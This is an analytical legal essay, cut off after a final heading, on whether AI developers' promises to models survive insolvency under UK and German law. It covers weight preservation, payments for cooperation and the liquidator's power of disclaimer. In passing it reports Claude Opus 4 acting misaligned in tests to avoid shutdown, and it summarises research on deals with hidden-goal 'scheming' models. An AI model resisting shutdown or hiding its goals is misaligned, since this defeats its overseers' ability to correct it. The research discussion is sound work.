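# Onerous contracts in UK and German insolvency law and the survival of promises to AI models

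## Company insolvency and the promises developers make to AI models

A company is insolvent when it cannot pay its debts as they fall due, or when it owes more than it owns. Insolvency proceedings usually put one person in charge of the company's assets. That person sells them, pays creditors in a statutory order, and decides what to do about contracts the company has not finished performing. Some of those contracts would cost more to perform than they would bring in. English lawyers call these contracts onerous, and in both England and Germany the person in charge has ways to stop performing them.

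AI developers have begun to make promises meant to benefit their models, called commitments to AI models here. Such a commitment costs the company money for years and brings its creditors nothing, much like an onerous contract. Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, has promised to keep the weights of its retired models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and nobody can run the model again without them. Some researchers want developers to go further and pay models for cooperating. No court in the UK or Germany has ruled on a commitment to an AI model, so anyone assessing what would happen to one in an insolvency has to reason from statutes and from cases about other kinds of contract.

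### The estate and the order of payment

Once proceedings open, the company's assets form the estate, which the person in charge holds for the creditors. Individual creditors mostly lose the right to sue or to seize assets, and instead wait to be paid in order of priority.

A bank with a mortgage is largely outside the queue because it can be paid from the proceeds of the mortgaged building. Priority costs, the debts of the proceedings themselves, are paid first. These are professional fees, rent for premises still in use, and supplies ordered after the opening. English lawyers call them expenses and German lawyers call them debts of the estate. In England, limited amounts of unpaid wages are paid next, then certain taxes. Lenders with a floating charge (security over a changing pool of assets such as stock) follow, although up to £800,000 of that pool goes to unsecured creditors. Germany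 abolished general priorities for wages and taxes in its Insolvency Code (*Insolvenzordnung*), in force since 1999.

Unsecured creditors, whose claims have neither priority nor security, share what remains. Each receives the same percentage of its claim, called the dividend. Shareholders come last and usually get nothing.

Under section 39 of the German Insolvency Code, a claim to something the company promised without getting anything in return ranks behind ordinary unsecured claims. A claim based on a purely charitable commitment to an AI model, even a binding one, would have this lower rank and usually be paid nothing.

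Unfinished contracts can upset this order. Suppose a company has agreed to build a machine for 100 and finds that it will cost 150. If the person in charge builds it, the customer gets everything it was promised while the other creditors get only a share of what they are owed, and those creditors have in effect paid the missing 50. If nobody builds it, the customer has a claim for damages alongside the other creditors' claims. If the contract is profitable for the company, the person in charge will want to keep it, but the other party may want to leave. Many contracts therefore contain an insolvency termination clause, which ends or changes the contract if a party becomes insolvent.

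A creditor whose contract no longer has to be performed is left with a claim for money, whatever the company originally promised. A trade supplier that recovers a fifth of its debt still has something of value. A model that was promised preservation may lose the whole benefit, because a fifth of a set of weights is useless. Even if the model's claim were paid in full, the money would help only if somebody still had a copy of the weights to store.

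### Four ways to run an insolvent company

*English liquidation* starts with a court order or a shareholders' resolution. A liquidator then sells the company's assets and pays its creditors, and the company is dissolved. Under section 178 of the Insolvency Act 1986, the liquidator may disclaim onerous property by giving notice. Onerous property covers unprofitable contracts and property that is hard to sell or carries burdens. Disclaimer ends the company's rights and liabilities under the contract or in the property. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own insolvency rules.

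The first aim of *English administration*, under Schedule B1 to the same Act, is to rescue the company. Failing that, the aim is a better result for creditors than liquidation would bring, often through a sale of the business. A moratorium restricts enforcement by creditors in the meantime. An English administrator has no power of disclaimer.

*German proceedings with an outsider in charge* begin when the court opens them and appoints an insolvency administrator (*Insolvenzverwalter*), who takes over management and control of the estate. The outcome may be a break-up, a sale of the business or a restructuring plan that creditors vote on. If neither side has fully performed a mutual contract, the insolvency administrator may choose under section 103 whether to perform it or refuse.

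In German debtor-in-possession proceedings (*Eigenverwaltung*), the existing managers stay in place under a court-appointed supervisor (*Sachwalter*). The company itself then chooses whether to perform a contract, and should do so in agreement with the supervisor. This could matter for a commitment to an AI model, because the people who made the promise may still be there to decide whether to keep it.

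### What Anthropic has promised

Anthropic made the best-known commitment to AI models in November 2025. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it undertook to preserve the weights of all publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use from then on, "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". It gave four reasons to worry about retiring models: users grow attached to particular ones, researchers lose access to them, models might, "most speculatively", have morally relevant preferences about being retired, and retirement could create safety risks. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 had engaged in misaligned behaviour to avoid shutdown when it faced replacement and had no other option.

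Anthropic called the pledge a small and low-cost first step. Keeping models available to the public is more expensive, and the cost rises roughly in line with the number of models served. Besides preserving the weights, Anthropic promised to interview each model before retirement and record any preferences about how the company develops and uses future models, but it did not commit to acting on them. In a pilot, Claude Sonnet 3.6's answers about its own retirement were mostly neutral and included a request for a standard interview process, which the company then wrote.

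Two documents from 2026 go somewhat further. *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out the character and values Anthropic wants its models to have, repeats the preservation pledge with an exception for extreme cases, such as a legal duty to delete. It also contains the only sentence in these documents about what happens if the company ceases to exist, in which Anthropic undertakes to "try to find a way" to keep the weights. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that Anthropic retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users and gave it a newsletter, after its interview answers had included a wish to share its reflections. Anthropic declined to promise the same for every model.

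The number of stored models keeps growing. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* documentation page listed nearly every model from Claude 1 to Claude Sonnet 3.7 as retired by May 2026. In August the page still included Anthropic's pledge to preserve models long term and its hope of making past models publicly available again "at some point".

When the pledge came out, other developers had apparently offered less. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* (2025), called the commitments excellent first steps that went beyond anything he had seen. Some critics think they don't address the main problem. Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an essay for the research group Anima Labs, objects to the way developers retire models in the first place. In the group's data, older Claude models are strongly averse to retirement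 and newer ones much less so. Starlight suspects that the change reflects damage rather than contentment. Storing the weights does not address that objection, but it keeps open the possibility of reversing a retirement.

Read literally, a pledge for the "lifetime of Anthropic as a company" would continue after insolvency proceedings open. An English company exists until its dissolution at the end of the liquidation, and a German one until it has distributed its assets and left the register. The pledge would therefore still apply while a liquidator was selling the servers, and would lapse only when the company no longer existed to keep it.

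Insolvency is a remote prospect for Anthropic itself. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the prospectus for the company's share offering, Mowshowitz (2026) put its cash at $131 billion, its cash flow for the first half of the year at positive $3.9 billion, and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. If a developer with similar finances did fail, its computing suppliers would presumably hold most of the unsecured claims, and any claim on a model's behalf would be tiny next to theirs.

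### Paying models to cooperate

Some researchers consider a more commercial kind of promise. *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, concerns a model that is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developer did not intend, and strategic enough to hide this. The model is also "early", meaning that it has at most about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control over the future. Its prospects without a deal are therefore poor, and a more capable successor, which probably won't share its goals, will replace it. A modest payment from humans could be worth more to such a model than sabotage that would help a successor with different goals.

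The developer might get a demonstration of the misalignment, a list of security holes, or honest work on safety research. In exchange, it would donate money to a foundation, earmarked for the model's interests. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people had tools good enough to check whether the model had kept its side of the deal, which might be long after the work was done.

The difficulty is getting the model to believe the offer. Redwood Research borrows from the political scientist James Fearon, who explained wars between rational states by private information, stakes that neither side will divide, and the inability to make binding promises. It treats the last as the main obstacle to deals with AI. A developer can make up for some doubt by offering more, but an implausibly generous offer looks fake. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* adds that developers control what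 a model remembers and perceives, and that they constantly test models in invented situations. A model would have good grounds to treat an offer of payment as one more test. The essay proposes a rule against deceiving models about deals, a fixed string of text that developers would use only in honest messages, and compensation for models that lose out by helping. Compensation depends on stored weights. If the developer has deleted the model, fair compensation is much harder to work out, and there may be nothing left to compensate.

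A developer can promise in good faith to pay an AI model and still become insolvent, leaving its creditors with perhaps 20 percent of what they are owed. A model that cooperates now in return for payment after later verification is exposed to this risk because it has given the developer unsecured credit, possibly for decades. Immediate payment avoids the problem, and Redwood Research favours it where a model can show improved behaviour at once, but developers cannot immediately verify much of what they would most like to buy.

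There is little evidence yet that offering models money changes their behaviour. Transformer's 2026 article *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic. They gave Claude 3 Opus the chance to object to tasks instead of deceiving the experimenters, and in some versions offered up to $4,000 for causes of the model's choice if it objected. The model took the deal more than 75 percent of the time, and the researchers did donate $4,000. But the money changed its behaviour no more than an offer to take the objection to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. This was only one experiment on an old model, but it hints that a credible promise to hear a model's objections may matter as much as the amount of money offered.

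Other people think developers should not make these deals at all. Rewarding confessions could teach a model to misbehave and keep evidence of it, as Transformer points out, and it is unclear whether a deal made in one conversation binds the model's other copies. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston who favours contract and property rights for AIs, told the magazine that confessing might be a bad deal for the model too, since its developer would then modify it or withhold it from use. The most basic objection is that a private company has no right to bargain with a system it knows to be hostile when the whole public bears the risk, and that a government that took the danger seriously would not allow it. This objection seems right when the developer promises power or a large share of future resources, but it is much less persuasive when the promise is a capped donation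 or the storage of a file.

### Who holds the claim, and whether there is one

A claim against an insolvent company is property, and its owner must have legal personality. In England, the owner can be a human being, a company or another body with legal personality. In Germany, section 1 of the Civil Code gives human beings legal capacity from birth, and other provisions give it to associations, foundations and companies. Neither country has a rule that makes an AI model a legal person, and a court would need one before it could treat a model as a creditor. The highest civil courts of both countries have refused to accept an AI system as the inventor on a patent, the UK Supreme Court in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents* (2023) and the German Federal Court of Justice in 2024, but those rulings concern patent law and don't directly settle anything about debts.

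Naming a model as the beneficiary of a promise doesn't allow the model to enforce it. In England, the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 allows a third party to enforce a contract made for its benefit, but the third party has to be a person. Section 328 of the German Civil Code likewise presupposes someone capable of holding the right. In the insolvency, the model counts only as an asset for sale, not as a creditor.

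A person or foundation can get round this by acting as the model's representative, contracting with the developer for the model's benefit and holding the claim in its own name. Redwood Research suggests a foundation whose trustees must represent the interests of misaligned AIs, but concedes that it might be hard to bind the trustees to that task.

A representative still needs a contract, and Anthropic's public pledge probably isn't one. English law requires agreement, an intention to create legal relations, and consideration, which is something given or promised in return. An announcement to the whole world can be an offer. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1892), a manufacturer had advertised £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using its product as directed, and the Court of Appeal made it pay. But Mrs Carlill had bought and used the smoke ball, whereas Anthropic asked nobody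 to do anything. A promise made in a deed needs no consideration, but a deed is a formal document that must be recognisable as a deed and that the company must execute and deliver, so a blog post does not qualify.

German law has no doctrine of consideration, and the pledge fails there for other reasons. A contract needs two parties who mean to bind themselves. If the pledge is a promise of a gift, section 518 of the Civil Code also requires a notary to record it. Free storage is arguably a service rather than a gift, in which case no notary is needed, but someone who agrees to provide a free service can usually end the agreement by giving notice at any time. Section 657 makes a public promise of a reward binding without acceptance, but only if someone performs the act that earns the reward.

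The constitution's wording also suggests that the pledge is not a contract. On its web page for the constitution, Anthropic says the document describes its "intentions" for Claude's values and behaviour and is written with Claude as its primary audience. A statement of intention addressed to something with no legal personality is a weak basis for a contract under UK or German law. If there is no contract, a liquidator or a German insolvency administrator would not need any special power to drop the pledge, because there would be nothing to disclaim. They could sell, keep or delete the weights like any other asset.

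### A worked example

The harder questions arise when a developer has made legally binding promises. Suppose that a developer signs a deed with a representative, promising to store a model's weights for 20 years at a cost of 100,000 a year, not to delete or retrain the model, and to pay 10 million to a foundation if later checks verify that the model cooperated. The representative must advise the developer on the model's interests throughout the term, so both sides have obligations left to perform until it ends. The figures are in pounds for an English developer and in euros for a German one. For the German version, assume also that a notary has recorded the contract and that the advice is a genuine return for the developer's promises, so the claim does not receive the low rank given to gratuitous ones.

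The developer becomes insolvent after five years. Once secured creditors, priority costs and any preferential claims have been paid, 100 million remains. Unsecured claims, including whatever the representative can claim, total 500 million, so the dividend is 20 percent.

The remaining 15 years of storage would cost 1.5 million in total, ignoring discounts for early payment. An unsecured claim for that amount would pay 300,000, enough for three years of storage. The 10 million claim would pay 2 million if the checks had already succeeded. If the checks have not yet taken place, somebody has to estimate the chance of success. At even odds, the claim would be valued at 5 million and pay 1 million. The promise not to delete or retrain the model has no obvious price.

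| Promise | Value of the claim | At a dividend of 20 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Storage for the remaining 15 years | 1.5 million | 300,000 |
| Payment, cooperation already verified | 10 million | 2 million |
| Payment, verification pending at even odds | 5 million | 1 million |
| No deletion or retraining | no obvious market value | uncertain |

If the storage bill ranked as a priority cost instead, the estate would pay all 1.5 million of it, and the dividend for the other creditors would fall from 20 percent to about 19.8 percent. That is a small loss, but the money belongs to those creditors, and a liquidator cannot give it away without a legal ground.

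## How an English liquidator disclaims a contract

The liquidator in the worked example has to close the company down, but the company's deed with the representative would require it to pay for storage for another 15 years. Liquidation does not by itself end a contract. The company can stop performing, but the liquidator cannot make the other side treat the contract as over. Disclaimer under section 178 of the Insolvency Act 1986 solves this problem because it does not need the other side's agreement.

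The power to disclaim began in personal bankruptcy in 1869, and company liquidators have had a version of it since the late 1920s. They use it mostly to get rid of leases. Much of the case law is therefore about rent and guarantors, and anyone applying those cases to a commitment to an AI model has to argue by analogy.

### The notice and the 28-day demand

Under section 178 of the Act, only the liquidator may disclaim onerous property. Onerous property includes unprofitable contracts and any other property that may give rise to a liability to pay money or perform an onerous act. The liquidator may disclaim even after taking possession of the property or trying to sell it, and even if the company is solvent.

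The liquidator fills in a form describing the property, signs and dates it, and serves it on everyone who appears to have an interest. The court no longer has to seal the form, according to *Disclaimers*, the guidance for official receivers, who act as liquidators in many court-ordered liquidations. An official receiver may also send a copy to anyone who ought to know in the public interest. If the property were the weights of an AI model, that could include a regulator or safety researchers.

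Section 178 sets no deadline for disclaiming, but a person "interested in the property" can set one by writing to the liquidator to demand a decision. A liquidator who does not disclaim within 28 days loses the power to disclaim that property, although the court can extend the period, even after it has run out. The Act does not define an interested person. The guidance excludes a local council chasing unpaid rates, because the council has no rights over the building itself. A representative should qualify, because they are a party to the contract. The model would not, and users who are attached to it presumably would not either.

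Under section 178, a liquidator who misses the deadline loses only the power to disclaim. The guidance goes further than the section in stating that the liquidator has adopted the agreement with all its obligations. The liquidator could still leave the storage bill unpaid, and the representative would have an unsecured claim for damages. So a representative gains little by requiring the liquidator to decide, and might prompt a disclaimer that a busy liquidator would otherwise never have made.

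Section 186 also lets the other party ask the court to rescind the contract, on terms that may include damages, which it can then claim in the liquidation. This suits a supplier who wants to be free to deal with somebody else, but it is of little use to a representative, which wants the promise kept.

### No permission and little review

Until the reforms of the mid-1980s, a liquidator needed the court's permission to disclaim, and judges could weigh the harm to other people. In *Re Katherine et Cie* (1932), the judge refused permission because disclaiming the lease would, under the law at the time, have released its guarantors and hurt the landlord. Under the old rule, a representative could have asked a judge to weigh the loss of a model against the cost of storing it.

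Parliament then removed the need for permission. The remaining check is section 168(5), which allows anyone aggrieved by a liquidator's decision to ask the court to reverse it. Estates Gazette's report of *Re Hans Place Ltd* shows how narrow this check is. The company rented offices in London for £175,000 a year. Its liquidator took office on 26 November 1991 and disclaimed the lease the same day. The landlord, who stood to lose its claims against two guarantors, asked the court to balance the interests as judges had done before. The judge refused, holding that a court would interfere only if the liquidator had acted in bad faith, or so perversely that no reasonable liquidator could have made the same decision. Disclaiming the lease that had caused the company's failure did not meet that test, and disclaiming a contract to pay for 15 years of storage surely wouldn't either.

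The judge declined to rule that harm to outsiders could never count, which may leave some room for a sympathetic liquidator. It would hardly be perverse to keep a model's weights for a few weeks, at trivial cost, so that the representative could collect a copy. A creditor who complained would face the same narrow test.

Whether a contract is unprofitable is a question of law that the court decides for itself, so a representative has a better chance of succeeding on that point.

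### What makes a contract unprofitable

The leading authority is the Court of Appeal's *Re SSSL Realisations (2002) Ltd* (2006). The Save group sold petrol from about 400 stations. The parent company bought the fuel and resold it to a subsidiary, which owned the premises and ran up a large debt to the parent. An insurer, AIG, guaranteed the fuel duty that the group owed. In return, the group companies signed a deed promising to reimburse AIG. Each also promised not to compete with AIG by claiming in another group company's insolvency until AIG had been paid in full.

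Both companies went into liquidation in May 2002. The subsidiary had about £39 million to distribute and owed its parent about £127 million, but the parent would get nothing if the deed remained binding. If the parent could claim, it would collect about £27 million for its own creditors, and AIG's payout from the subsidiary would fall from about £6.7 million to £2.1 million. The parent's liquidators therefore tried to disclaim the deed as an unprofitable contract.

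The Court of Appeal refused to allow it. Lord Justice Chadwick adopted five principles that an Australian judge had drawn from earlier cases in both countries:

- An unprofitable contract imposes continuing financial obligations that harm the creditors, presumably without a sufficient benefit in return.
- It must give rise to future liabilities.
- A contract qualifies if it will delay the winding-up because performance takes a long time and involves spending that the company may not recover.
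- Being financially disadvantageous is not enough. The nature and cause of the disadvantage matter.
- Nor is it enough that the company could have made a better bargain.

For Chadwick, a contract is unprofitable if performing its future obligations would hinder the liquidator in selling the company's property and paying creditors within a reasonable time.

The deed cost the parent's creditors a great deal of money, but it only stopped the parent from collecting a debt. It did not require the parent to spend anything or do anything over time. The parent had also already received AIG's help in deferring the duty, and its promise not to collect the debt was part of what it gave in return. AIG had asked for that promise because a group company might become insolvent, so a disclaimer would have defeated its purpose.

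The liquidators could not bring the deed under the second kind of onerous property either. The trial judge held, and Chadwick agreed, that property has to include some benefit for its holder and that the deed no longer gave the parent any. They also held that a promise to refrain from something is not a liability to pay money or perform an act.

But he thought the same deed might be unprofitable if it exposed a company to a future cash demand of unknown size that delayed the distribution. He also thought the result might be different if the restriction were temporary, presumably because the liquidators would then have to wait for it to lapse before they could collect the debt.

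### Testing the three promises

The storage promise in the worked example clearly fails this test, and a court would almost certainly treat a contract like this as unprofitable. It requires the company to spend 100,000 a year for 15 more years, long after a liquidator would hope to have finished. In return, the company gets the representative's advice on the model's interests, which is valuable to a developer still in business but worth nothing to one that is closing.

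The effect of disclaimer on the 10 million payment depends on timing. If the checks have already confirmed that the model cooperated, the company owes the money. The Court of Appeal quoted an Australian judge's view that disclaimer cannot end obligations that have already accrued. A liquidator would have no reason to try anyway, because the representative is only an unsecured creditor for the 10 million. If the checks are still to come, the debt is conditional. The same judge thought that a liquidator might be able to end a conditional obligation, and called it a question of degree.

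The model has already done its part, much as AIG had when it guaranteed the duty, but this is of limited help. The trial judge in the Save case said that if AIG's price had been payable in money, AIG would have had to claim for it like any other creditor. The representative therefore has an unsecured claim, with or without a disclaimer, and somebody has to estimate its value. The more serious, practical danger is that if the deed obliges the developer to give the checkers access to the model and its records, a disclaimer ends that duty too, and nobody may ever find out whether the model kept its side of the deal.

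The promise not to delete or retrain the model is the hardest to classify. Not retraining the model costs nothing, but keeping it costs money unless somebody else pays for the disk. If the only copy is on servers the liquidator must sell or in a cloud account the liquidator must close, the promise is really an obligation to store the model, and the liquidator would probably disclaim it too.

A bare promise not to retrain looks much more like AIG's deed. It could still cost the creditors money if it also stopped the developer from selling the weights to anyone who would not accept the same restriction. Suppose buyers would pay 40 million for unrestricted weights and 30 million for restricted ones, and the 100 million available to unsecured creditors includes the higher price. The restriction would then cut the dividend from 20 to 18 percent. On the Court of Appeal's reasoning, that loss alone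 would not make the contract unprofitable, because a lower price is only a worse bargain. But the liquidator could probably disclaim the promise if the restriction drove every buyer away, or gave the representative a veto that held up the sale for months.

But all three promises are in one deed. Section 178 refers to "any unprofitable contract", which suggests that a liquidator disclaims a contract as a whole. A liquidator who disclaimed the deed because of the storage promise would then probably end the restraint too. A developer and a representative who wanted the restraint to last would do better to put it in a separate deed that requires no spending. Even then, a liquidator could argue that the two deeds form a single bargain. The liquidators in the Save case made a similar argument about the deed and the wider contract with AIG. It didn't help them, but the wider contract in that case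 contained nothing else that obstructed the liquidation.

### The Glencore royalty

In July 2026 the Supreme Court of New South Wales had to decide whether liquidators could drop a restriction on the sale of a coal mine. Corrs' *Royalty rights survive attempted liquidation disclaimer* (2026) reports that the mining group Glencore sold the Tahmoor mine to the GFG Alliance group in 2018. Under a royalty deed, Tahmoor owed Glencore a payment on coal from a new part of the mine. The parties valued the deed at about US$21.6 million around the time of the sale. The deed also barred Tahmoor from transferring its mining rights without Glencore's consent, but Glencore had to consent if the buyer was suitable and took over the deed.

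Tahmoor went into liquidation in March 2026. Its liquidators found a buyer and asked the court to let them drop the royalty. *An important new precedent on the Liquidator’s power of disclaimer*, by Mallesons, the firm that acted for Glencore, reports that the buyer would pay an equivalent royalty to the liquidators if the royalty deed ended. The mine would therefore carry a royalty either way, and the dispute was about who would receive it.

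Justice Black refused. The royalty reduced the price of the mine, but this was only a comparative disadvantage and did not make the deed unprofitable. The consent requirement, as written, would have made it unprofitable, because it gave Glencore control over the sale. But Glencore had removed that obstacle by consenting in advance to any buyer the liquidators chose, provided the buyer took over the deed. The liquidators objected that a party should not be able to save its contract by giving up the onerous parts. Australasian Lawyer's *NSW court refuses liquidators' bid to abandon Glencore royalty deed* (2026) reports that the judge thought such concessions served the purpose of the law, since they left liquidators with less need to disclaim.

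The judge was also prepared to grant an injunction against a sale in breach of the deed unless the liquidators agreed to comply with it. Glencore probably had no property right in the mine, but he thought it did not need one to get the injunction.

An Australian liquidator may disclaim an unprofitable contract without permission and may ask the court for permission to disclaim other contracts. Justice Black also refused that permission, because a disclaimer would have transferred wealth from Glencore to the unsecured creditors and unsettled royalty arrangements generally. An English liquidator cannot ask for permission to disclaim a contract that is not unprofitable, so in that respect a restraint that is not unprofitable is safer in England than in Australia.

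The ruling does not bind English courts, but they may well find it persuasive, since the Court of Appeal took its own test largely from Australian cases. Given the ruling, the representative in the worked example could release the developer from the storage promise, collect a copy of the weights at its own expense, and agree in advance to any buyer who accepts the ban on retraining. Little in the deed would then delay the liquidation. The representative would lose the storage money, but it could expect to receive only a fraction of that anyway.

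An injunction matters because the representative's only alternative, if the liquidator breaks the promise, is a claim for damages that ranks with the other unsecured claims. The trial judge in the Save case said it would be "an extraordinary use of language" to call such damages an expense of the liquidation. But he thought a court should enforce AIG's restriction by injunction if necessary, and the Court of Appeal agreed.

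A goodwill promise can be made by deed without consideration, but courts do not normally grant injunctions to someone who gave nothing in return. The Tahmoor liquidators made this argument and lost only because Glencore had taken on obligations of its own, such as confidentiality. In the worked example, the representative's duty to advise should be enough. A developer that wants an enforceable restraint should include a similar duty on the other party in its deed.

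### What survives for guarantors and other third parties

A disclaimer releases the company from its liabilities under the contract, starting on the date of the notice. It changes other people's rights and liabilities only as far as that release requires.

The House of Lords worked out what that means in *Hindcastle Ltd v Barbara Attenborough Associates Ltd and others*, a case about an office on Oxford Street. According to Estates Gazette's report, the original tenant had transferred a 20-year lease to a second company, whose director guaranteed the rent, and that company transferred it to a third. The rent had nearly tripled by the time the third company went into liquidation in 1992 and its liquidator disclaimed the lease. The landlord sued the original tenant, the second company and the director, who argued that nobody could owe rent under a lease that had ceased to exist.

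He lost, as Lord Nicholls held that the lease was over for the insolvent tenant but that the obligations of guarantors and earlier tenants continued as though it were still running. Lord Nicholls admitted that this was artificial. But the landlord had wanted guarantors in case a tenant became insolvent, and a disclaimer that released them would have defeated that purpose. In a later case, summarised in the Law Gazette's *Landlord and tenant*, a guarantor argued that she was liable only while the tenant was bound, and that the disclaimer had released the tenant. The court treated *Hindcastle* as having settled the effect of a disclaimer on guarantees.

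This makes a guarantee one of the better protections available to the representative. If a solvent parent company, investor or insurer has guaranteed the storage bill, the guarantee survives a disclaimer by the developer's liquidator. The guarantor loses its right to recover the money from the developer and can only claim for that loss in the liquidation. A guarantee from another company in the same group is worth less, because companies in a group tend to fail together, as the Save companies did.

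Under *Hindcastle*, a landlord who takes back the premises can no longer claim future rent from the guarantor. A guarantor might use the same reasoning against a representative who collected the weights from the liquidator and began storing them elsewhere. A carefully written guarantee would cover storage costs wherever the weights are.

### Putting a figure on the loss

Anyone who suffers loss because of a disclaimer becomes a creditor for the amount of that loss. The House of Lords explained how to measure the loss in a case usually known as *Re Park Air Services* (1999). Estates Gazette's report, *Christopher Moran Holdings Ltd v Bairstow and another*, describes a company with a 25-year lease at more than four times the market rent. The company was solvent but went into voluntary liquidation in December 1994, and the liquidators disclaimed the lease the next day. The landlord claimed more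 than £5.3 million, the difference between the rent it would have received and what it could expect from new tenants.

The trial judge reduced the loss to £1,053,000, partly because the landlord would receive the money years before the rent was due. The Court of Appeal thought no such discount applied and raised the figure to £2,548,899. The House of Lords restored the discount at 8.5 percent a year. A disclaimer replaces the right to future rent with an immediate right to compensation, so courts value the loss as they would damages for breach of contract. They deduct whatever the claimant can save or earn elsewhere and set the discount rate based on the evidence in each case.

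The same method reduces the representative's claims. At a discount rate of 8.5 percent, 15 years of storage at 100,000 a year, paid at the end of each year, has a present value of about 830,000, compared with 1.5 million undiscounted. At 4 percent it would be about 1.1 million. If the representative could buy equivalent storage for 20,000 a year, its loss would be a fifth as large. For the conditional payment, we can assume even odds of success and checks in ten years.

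| Promise | Loss before discount | Loss discounted at 8.5 percent | At a dividend of 20 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage at 100,000 a year for 15 years | 1,500,000 | 830,000 | 166,000 |
| Storage, if a substitute costs 20,000 a year | 300,000 | 166,000 | 33,000 |
| Payment of 10 million, even odds, checks in ten years | 5,000,000 | 2,210,000 | 442,000 |

In the first row, the dividend would pay for less than two years of storage at the contract price. The second row might be better for the model, though it looks worse, because 33,000 would buy about 20 months of the cheaper storage, after which the representative would need to find only 20,000 a year. Both rows assume that the representative can get a copy of the weights.

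The representative may not have suffered any loss. Section 178(6) compensates a "person", and the model is not legally a person. The foundation that signed the deed is, but deleting a model doesn't make the foundation any poorer, and English law normally compensates claimants only for their own losses.

In *Linden Gardens* (1993) the House of Lords applied an exception and allowed a property owner to recover damages from a builder for a loss suffered by the company that later bought the property. The parties could foresee that a later owner would suffer from bad work, and the buyer had no claim of its own. A model has no claim of its own either, but the exception concerns a loss suffered by another legal person, so a court would have to extend it to cover a model. Lord Griffiths took a broader view in the same case. If a man pays a builder to repair the roof of his wife's house and the builder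 does it badly, the man has not received what he paid for and should recover the cost of putting it right. On that view the representative could claim the cost of storing the weights elsewhere, whoever benefits from the storage. This seems the better argument, although it has not become a settled general rule.

When the breach is deletion or retraining, there may be nothing to put right. The Supreme Court held in *One Step v Morris-Garner* (2018) that damages can sometimes reflect the price a claimant could reasonably have charged for releasing the other side from its promise, but only where the breach took away a right that was a valuable asset. A representative could argue that a contractual right to stop a company from altering a particular model is such an asset, but a liquidator would reply that nobody has ever bought or sold such a right. The parties could avoid much of this dispute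 by agreeing in advance on a fixed sum for breach, as long as the sum was not out of all proportion to the interest it protected and was not payable only because of insolvency.

None of these methods values the model's own loss. If models have interests, this omission is the largest gap in the law of disclaimer, and paying creditors a higher dividend would not fix it.

### Disclaiming the weights and dissolving the company

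A liquidator might also want to get rid of the weights of older models. A failed developer's newest model would probably be its most valuable asset, and the liquidator would sell it. But if nobody will buy the older models and keeping them costs money, their weights look like onerous property, provided that weights are property at all. English courts have been reluctant to treat pure information as property. Copyright may or may not protect weights, but the disk that holds them is certainly property.

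The Act defines property very widely, and the courts have read the definition generously. In *Celtic Extraction* (1999), reported in Estates Gazette as *Official Receiver v Environment Agency*, two insolvent companies held waste licences, one for a landfill site near Swansea and the other for a chemical treatment site in Wrexham. The work needed at Wrexham might have cost £300,000. The Environment Agency argued that the licences could end only in the ways that environmental law provided. The Court of Appeal held that the licences were property, because a holder could transfer them and buyers paid for them, and that the liquidator could disclaim them, because Parliament would have needed clear words to exclude section 178.

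This matters for proposals to require developers by law to preserve their models. If Parliament made preservation a condition of a licence that every developer had to hold, a liquidator might be able to disclaim the licence, leaving the public to pay for storage or lose the models. A statute meant to protect models in an insolvency would have to exclude disclaimer expressly.

A liquidator may not need to disclaim a model's weights. *Disclaimers* notes that liquidators can abandon many worthless assets and need to give notice only for those that carry obligations. If a cloud provider stores the weights, the liquidator can disclaim the hosting contract or stop paying, and the provider will eventually delete the files. If the weights are on the company's own servers, the liquidator will probably wipe the disks before selling them. Old models are more likely to disappear in one of these ways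 than through a decision about the models themselves.

If the liquidator disclaims the weights, section 181 allows the court to transfer them to someone who claims an interest in them or remains liable in respect of them. A representative with only a contractual promise probably has no such interest. A guarantor of the storage bill might have a better case because it remains liable. Someone who already owns a share of the weights, or has a buyer's rights in them, is in a stronger position still, since those rights can survive a disclaimer.

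Three months after the registrar of companies records the end of the liquidation, the company dissolves. Under section 1012 of the Companies Act 2006, anything it still owns passes to the Crown as ownerless property (*bona vacantia*). The Crown does not take over the company's contractual promises. It usually sells what it receives, and it may disclaim property it doesn't want. If the liquidator has already wiped the servers, the Crown could receive the copyright in a model after every copy has been deleted.

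Suppose an English developer put Anthropic's pledge into a binding deed and promised to keep the weights "for the lifetime of the company". Dissolution would end the promise, but the liquidator could disclaim it much earlier. The deed would impose continuing costs with no return, so it would probably be unprofitable even though it could not delay the dissolution. The wording would also reduce the compensation claim. If the liquidator disclaimed the deed two years before dissolution, the representative would have lost two years of storage rather than 15. At 8.5 percent, that is a loss of about 177,000 and a dividend of about 35,000. A fixed term of years therefore protects a model better than a promise that lasts only as long as the company.

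An interested person can ask for a company's dissolution to be postponed, which might give a representative time to arrange a transfer. A court can also restore a dissolved company to the register, usually within six years, and the law then treats the company as if it had existed all along. The "lifetime" in the pledge would resume, but restoration would not bring back any lost files.

### Scotland

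Section 178 does not apply in Scotland, which has no statutory equivalent for companies. A Scottish liquidator can decline to continue with a contract, and the other party then has an unsecured claim for damages. The financial result for the storage promise would be much the same as in England.

The rule is different for property and licences. In a 2013 case about the Scottish Coal Company, the Inner House of the Court of Session held that liquidators could not simply abandon opencast mining land or the environmental licences that went with it, which is close to the opposite of *Celtic Extraction*. A legal duty to preserve a model, if attached to a licence, would therefore be more likely to survive a liquidation in Scotland than in England, although the estate might still run out of money to perform it.

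## How an English administrator stops performing without a power to reject

An English administrator, like a Scottish liquidator, has no statutory power to disclaim contracts. When a developer goes into administration, its deed with the representative stays in force, including the promises to store the model and not to delete or retrain it. The company can still break those promises, and the representative usually cannot make it keep them.

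### How a breach becomes an unsecured claim

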